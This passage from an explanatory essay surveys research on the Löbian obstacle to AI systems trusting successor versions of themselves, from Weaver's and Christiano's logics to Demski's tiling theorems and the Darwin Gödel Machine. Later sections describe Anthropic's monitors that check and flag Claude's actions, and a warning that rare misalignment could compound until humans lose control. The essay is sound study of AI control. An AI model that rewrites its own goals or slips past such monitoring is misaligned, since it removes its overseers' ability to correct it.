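Another workaround uses a logic in which Löb's argument fails. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, adds a predicate "assertible", which means that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and an agent may act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A, so the agent can use a proof found by another machine without checking it line by line. Weaver gives up the general step from "A is assertible" to "A", and also the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility. Letting the second machine act for itself is harder, and for this Weaver needs an endless list of unspecified constants, each larger by one than the next. He suspects that any solution will involve something similarly nonstandard. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics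 for Reflective Agents*, instead drops positive introspection, the principle that an agent who knows or believes something also knows or believes that it does. Löb's proof needs this principle, so without it the agent can consistently hold that whatever it knows is true, though it doesn't always know what it knows. This may suit a model of human knowledge, but it doesn't help an agent that believes exactly what it can prove in PA, because PA proves that whatever is provable is provably provable.

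### Knowing one's own probabilities, almost

Christiano proposed replacing proof with probability at the November 2012 workshop. The proposal started from Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because such a definition would allow the sentence "this sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents a result by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász that a language can still contain its own probability function.

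Write P(A) for the probability that the system assigns to A. The result says that there is a consistent way to assign probabilities that obeys this rule:

If a < P(A) < b, then the system assigns probability 1 to the statement "a < P(A) < b".

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the rule with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." A system that knew its own probabilities exactly could not consistently assign any probability to this sentence. If it gave the sentence 20%, for example, it would know the sentence was true and should give it 100%. If it gave the sentence 30% or more, it would know the sentence was false and should give it 0%.

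Christiano's system gives the sentence a probability of 30% but can describe that probability only approximately. It assigns a 100% probability to the value lying between 29.99% and 30.001%, or within any narrower range around 30%. It leaves open which side of 30% the value is on, giving a 30% chance that it is slightly below, the same as the chance that the sentence is true. In the comments, Christiano called the loss of exact statements a modest limitation and compared it to programming, where one doesn't rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

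The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but gives no way to compute one. Yudkowsky gave this as one reason the Löbian obstacle was still unsolved. The other was that nobody had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use the system.

Later results made the second gap look more serious. The rule above describes the system from outside. The Alignment Forum post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the system cannot assign positive probability to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and obey a version of the rule stated inside the system. This looks a lot like the original difficulty with T.

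According to Fallenstein and Soares, agents based on Christiano's system also run into the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as agents based on proof do. Another forum post, *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, shows that the paradox also arises with reflective oracles, which are derived from Christiano's system and answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. The oracle can consistently answer that the button will certainly get pressed, but that no particular agent will press it. This supports Fallenstein's view in the interview that probability alone would not remove the problem.

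### Agents that maximise expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use probability differently. Their agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, without needing to prove that the action is good. It trusts a later version of itself if it doesn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and then try to prove that such agents tile.

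Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit itself to before learning what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it gives the agent 100 dollars if the agent would have paid on heads. An ordinary agent refuses to pay once the coin has landed heads, so before the flip it would have wanted to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays without needing the rewrite.

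The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. It assumes a fair environment, meaning that rewards and punishments depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. The agent could then achieve anything it could achieve by modifying itself just by behaving the same way without the modification, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decision-maker to trust.

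A more realistic agent chooses its response to one situation at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 dollars for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to choose red, it chooses red too, and it would then have a reason to modify itself. A second theorem assumes that such coordination failures don't occur, but Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying because the agent's trust in its own decisions follows almost directly from the assumption.

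Their main theorem uses five assumptions. The proof compares two options for an agent in situation A, which could either solder one of its circuits so that it will take action x in situation B or leave the circuit alone.

1. Soldering is worth as much as only pretending to solder and then taking x in B anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption. Another assumption limits each modification to one response and forbids it from forcing further modifications.
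2. Pretending to solder and taking x is worth at most as much as the best pair of actions for A and B.
3. The best pair is worth at most what the agent expects from its best action in A if, in B, it does "whatever the best pair requires", without knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".
4. What the best pair requires in B is also what the agent would choose there by itself. This assumption rules out coordination traps.
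5. The agent knows that it will choose in this way, so the description of its choice in B adds no information. What remains is the expected utility of its best ordinary action in A.

So soldering is never strictly better than the best action that leaves the circuit alone.

Line 3 is the most important assumption. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from one particular action in B but only 8 from "whatever turns out best", because it isn't sure it will find the right action. It would then rather solder the circuit than trust its later judgement. Line 3 rules this out by requiring the agent to value its future choice as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

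They call their results mathematical sketches. The proof also requires an agent that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano's system could supply such probabilities, but it isn't computable. The theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself.

Demski has nevertheless lost interest in the Löbian approach because, Demski says, probabilistic results seem strong enough and rely on less suspicious-looking solutions. Demski also thinks that maximising expected value describes an agent better, and would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than require a proof of safety for every action. Reasoning similar to Löb's may still matter for cooperation between agents, though Demski hopes to use Payor's lemma there instead. MATS's *Abram Demski*, an AI safety training programme's page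 on Demski's research, describes the current question as when one learning process with limited reasoning power should come to trust another.

A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, addresses the assumption in line 3 for such learners. It lets the agent underestimate the value of its future choice by ε. The rest of the proof doesn't magnify this error, so the agent prefers a modification by at most ε. The agent faces the same decision repeatedly and tests hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. Under the paper's conditions on learning, the average error and the average preference for self-modification both tend to zero.

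The proof still assumes that what the agent does in one situation carries no information about what it does in another. The paper offers two ways to drop this assumption. The agent can restrict itself to cases where its chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives whatever it does in the other situation, but it may then miss the best overall policy. Alternatively, it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. An agent that acts only once cannot do this. In both versions, a modification can still change only one response.

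An average that tends to zero is also a weak guarantee against irreversible self-modification. It allows occasional rounds in which the agent strongly prefers to modify itself, and the agent could make the irreversible change in any one of them.

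## Whether real AI systems face the obstacle

A practical AI will be uncertain about many things, so it won't be able to prove that its actions lead to good outcomes. Fallenstein says this in the interview and calls the agent that relies only on proofs a toy model. When Muehlhauser asks whether the obstacle would still matter for a realistic AI, Fallenstein gives two reasons to think the work has a decent chance of being relevant.

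### Why probability might not be enough

Fallenstein thought it unlikely that the problem would just go away once an AI reasoned with probabilities. One reason is that Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results, proved by diagonal arguments, that limit how far a system can reason about itself. Turing showed that no program can tell for every program whether it will run forever. If such a program existed, we could write a second one that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. According to MIRI's interview, similar arguments apply to simple ways of reasoning with probabilities.

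Later results only partly support this. Christiano's probabilistic system can't confirm its own coherence, but the agents Demski and colleagues describe trust their later selves under certain assumptions.

Christiano was not convinced that the problem matters much for safety. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital, he argues that people trust their own judgement because of its track record, not because of an axiom. An AI could treat its own conclusions like a wise colleague's opinions, as strong evidence that further evidence can overturn. If it discovers that it gave 49% probability to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability", it can treat the discovery as new evidence and start believing the sentence. But that change of mind makes the sentence false, and this approach leaves open what the AI should believe next.

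### A billion rewrites

Fallenstein's other reason is that an AI that rewrites itself billions of times can keep its goals only if the chance of going wrong at each step is tiny. In the interview, Fallenstein says a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success.

If each of n rewrites has an independent probability p of going wrong, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a billion rewrites with a risk of one in 100 billion each, this is about e^(−0.01), or 99%. If the risk per rewrite is one in a billion, the chance falls to 37%, and if it is one in 100 million, to about one in 22,000. Even if the risks aren't independent, the chance in the first case is at least 99%, because the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate risks, which is 1%.

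Testing can't establish such a small risk. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 100 billion, we would need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure. No one could run even one relevant trial, because the question is what an early rewrite will lead to after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. Fallenstein concludes that we need abstract reasoning we can be extremely confident in, and that computer-checked proof is the only kind we know.

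Such a proof covers only an ideal computer. In a real computer, a cosmic ray can still flip a transistor, so Fallenstein would add error correction and use ordinary probability to estimate the remaining risk.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, said he would try a martingale before mathematical logic. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the quantity starts at 1 and never becomes negative, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Someone who found a measure of how far an AI had drifted from its goals, and showed that it never rose on average, could therefore bound the risk over any number of rewrites without making each rewrite perfectly predictable.

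Fallenstein replied that this is a more flexible version of the same sum, which allows slightly larger risks in some circumstances but still requires extreme confidence at most steps. Fallenstein seems right about the total, since a martingale can't reduce the sum of many separate risks of disaster. It does allow harmless drift at every step, but somebody would still have to find the measure and show that it doesn't rise on average, including for designs nobody can yet simulate.

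In his essay, Christiano instead challenges the number of rewrites. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as productive, and by then the AI has made most of the earlier design work obsolete. He therefore thinks we should talk about tens of changes at most, and that batching small changes would reduce the speed by less than a quarter. A risk of one in 1,000 per change is low enough for a 99% chance of getting through ten changes. That is 100 million times the risk Fallenstein's figure allows, and ordinary engineering sometimes achieves a risk that low.

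The improved AI will keep rewriting itself, and those later changes also carry risks. Christiano argues that an AI with human-level reasoning can take over the problem, because it will also be as good as people are at judging whether a system is reliable. This works over a long line of successors only if the risks shrink quickly enough. If the first change carried a risk of 0.5% and each later change carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never reach 1%. Whether better AI would reduce the risk this way is an empirical question. Christiano expects earlier versions to help by monitoring their successors, and he thinks bugs that quietly change a system's goals while leaving everything else intact are rare.

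### People who change without proofs

Muehlhauser also described an imaginary John Doe, who isn't built out of logic but feels he could modify himself many times and keep his goals, given enough time to think about each change. If Doe is right, some method other than formal proof must be good enough for this.

Fallenstein thinks John underestimates the problem. People already change themselves, but these changes are small compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and a self-improving AI would probably go much further than that. Muehlhauser gives the example of his own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which greatly changed how he handled evidence, though his brain's reward system kept using the same learning algorithm.

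Fallenstein thinks that if John did succeed, it would be by proving theorems and having a computer check the proofs. This is the weakest of the replies, because it assumes what John denies. People have not yet been able to rewrite their brains, so there is no evidence either way about what careful informal reasoning could achieve.

Fallenstein and Steinhardt argued about the same case in a forum discussion after the interview. Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain making billions of small changes to itself. The emulation would end up with different values, stop working, or give up after realising that it couldn't be confident enough. Fallenstein said that a convincing argument to the contrary would be a reason to worry less about the obstacle. Fallenstein suggested that they differed because Steinhardt thought there was probably some way of reasoning, closer to human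 thought than to logic, that escapes Löb's theorem and is still safe enough. Steinhardt largely agreed with this description.

### The missing example

Steinhardt's main complaint in that discussion was that MIRI had no concrete example. Researchers in program analysis regularly prove facts about real programs, although no method works for every program. His experience in AI and verification suggested that the theoretical limits rarely matter. An AI could choose rewrites that are easy to verify. For instance, it could divide the possible world states into finitely many regions, list every move between regions that the new program might cause, and check the list.

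Fallenstein answered that the designers of a first AI can't examine the millionth AI in the line, because a much more intelligent machine will build it on principles they don't know. They have to argue that each AI builds only safe AIs, so the millionth will be safe as well. The first AI isn't intelligent enough to examine the millionth either, so it needs the same argument, and Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle when it tries to argue this way. On this account, the obstacle has nothing to do with programs that are too hard to analyse. Steinhardt's method checks what one particular program does, and it is hard to see how the method would extend to a program whose successors nobody has designed yet.

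There were toy models with the problem, but Fallenstein conceded being unable to write down a real-world self-rewriting AI that ran into it, because nobody could write down any general AI for the real world.

Yudkowsky was similarly modest about the tiling paper, which doesn't claim that the difficulty will block AI or that its formalism would suit a real AI. He described the paper as a way to start on a hard conceptual problem by inventing a simple model and confronting a precise difficulty in it. This limited aim makes the work easier to defend, but it also means the paper can't by itself show that practical systems will face the obstacle.

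### The reviewers of 2016

Three years later, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of MIRI's recent research, including Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on their theorem-prover implementation. Its four technical advisers included Christiano and Steinhardt, who had already taken sides, and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. Two of the four reviewed the paper, but Open Philanthropy did not identify them in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

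An outside expert called the implementation an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people worldwide had the background to begin such a project immediately. The expert also noted that nobody had yet used it on an actual self-updating program, and that it seemed to lack a working proof checker inside the logic.

Both advisers doubted that the obstacle was real. The first thought that a probabilistic reasoner could rely on the same evidence of its own reliability that people use, and that we would probably never understand practical AI well enough to prove strong claims about it. He or she added that anyone who found the case clear-cut had probably not engaged with the argument. The second expected AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. This adviser suggested that one could give even a theorem-proving AI enough layers of trust for any finite number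 of successors, or let it improve separate modules that only had to keep certain weak properties.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that MIRI had tried modules and found that they didn't help. Finite layers worked in a sense, he wrote, but didn't address the underlying problem, which was that the best models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle reasoning about themselves. He added that a rule of thumb probably won't work very well if the method it approximates doesn't work.

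But Soares agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based, and that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't run into analogous problems. This concedes much of Fallenstein's first reason. Soares said the remaining disagreement was about how hard it would be to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 but decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are all built with deep learning.

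### Self-improvement by testing

Some of these systems now modify their own code. This work is modeled on Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test because they think that, in practice, most changes can't be proved beneficial. For example, an extra testing tool may help one language model and confuse another.

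Their system works in rounds and starts with a single coding agent. The agent consists of a fixed language model and a Python program that gives the model a tool for running commands and another for editing files.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code.
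3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to more tasks, and the best agents attempt up to 200.
4. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Keeping weaker agents helped, since scores fell twice along the line that led to the best agent. Progress soon slowed when the agent that wrote the changes stayed fixed.

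The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise here because the loop never infers that a change is good from a proof that it is good. The agents also can't change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, so they never have to justify them.

The assurance is correspondingly weak, because passing all 200 tests would show only, with 95% confidence, that an agent fails on fewer than about 1.5% of similar tasks. The tests also measure coding rather than goals. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations. They ran the agents in a sandbox with time limits, monitored the changes and recorded every agent's ancestry, and they found no harmful behaviour.

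Other systems leave less of the process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can also be modified. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure addresses a question similar to the one Fallenstein's agent must settle about a successor, but it relies on observing descendants instead of proving something about all of them.

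AI also does a growing share of the work on its next generation. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. To produce the estimate, Claude studied how the company carries out its tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them.

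Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch errors, not on making them nearly impossible. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), one system checks actions before the agents carry them out, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or at least 20,000 actions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read the 50 or so most urgent. These rates aren't directly comparable to Fallenstein's one in 100 billion, because a blocked action is far less serious than a corrupted goal.

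This could work for a few dozen changes under human supervision, as Christiano expects. It is less reassuring if AI takes over the whole process. In a report quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic warns that rare cases of misalignment could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them." This is the same danger as in Fallenstein's sum, and it doesn't depend on Löb's theorem.

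### Who writes the proofs

Muehlhauser also objected that formal verification scales badly, because the computations become too large and people have to spend many hours specifying exactly what the system should do. Fallenstein had already granted that verification is so difficult and time-consuming that people apply it only to small parts of safety-critical systems, but still expected a future AI to prove theorems about all its own components.

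Fallenstein answered that an AI would be better than people at proving programs correct and wouldn't get tired of long chains of boring lemmas. One could also design it so that its intuitions about why a program worked were easy to turn into formal proofs. It wouldn't have to prove everything. For image recognition, where it can recover from mistakes, it might prove only that the algorithm always finishes in time. It would need to prove much more about the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.

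The forecast about labour is coming true. Nada Amin's program *climber* prompts a language model for new axioms for a simple logic, each with a proof that the axiom is true. The model writes the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean rejects the proof, the program sends the error message back to the model, which tries again. A typical run ends with Lean accepting standard laws of logic, such as the law that a statement is true if its denial leads to a contradiction.

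Laws like these are easy to state exactly, but nobody has done the same for "this rewrite keeps the AI's goals" when the system's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. One can prove that a program multiplies those numbers correctly, but that doesn't show what the resulting system will try to do. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* also points out that a language model isn't a formal theory, so it isn't clear what its consistency would mean. AI can do some of the tedious work of writing proofs, but the part of Muehlhauser's objection about specifications still stands.

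### Changes that carry their own proofs

Amin's 2026 proposal applies such proofs to self-modification. A language model, a person or a search program proposes a change with evidence that it is acceptable. A small trusted checker, called the gate, then admits or rejects the change, so the proposer doesn't need to be trusted.

Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs. Each level runs the one below, and a program can change the rules by which the level above runs it. A change passes the gate only with a Lean proof that everything that already worked will still give the same result. One change that passes lets a number act as a multiplier, so that applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24, while 1 plus 2 is still 3. A change that would double every numerical result does not pass, because no such proof exists.

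The gate at each level can also be changed, through the gate one level up. Amin's code repository *lean-grey* contains a Lean proof that the whole tower stays safe whatever its programs do, if every acceptance policy available to it is sound. This condition is necessary because, under a policy that accepts everything, a program can install a change that makes basic operations return 0. Each level can verify changes to the level below but not to itself. Amin suspects that no program in the tower can verify that the tower meets the soundness condition, but hasn't yet proved this.

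In *climber*, the new axioms can also be the soundness schema for the original logic. The extended logic then proves that the original one is consistent, which repeats the step from PA(0) to PA(1), and Lean checks that the new axioms are true. The program has taken one such step, and going further would require a separate notion of provability for each level.

A system built on Amin's proposal may be able to change itself a great deal without meeting the Löbian obstacle, though the proposal doesn't remove it. Each change to the interpreter has to preserve existing results, and one can prove that it does without assuming that whatever later versions prove is true. Lean checks these proofs from outside the system and stays the same. To replace Lean with a new checker of equal strength, the system would have to prove in Lean that whatever the new checker accepts is true, which Löb's theorem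 prevents.
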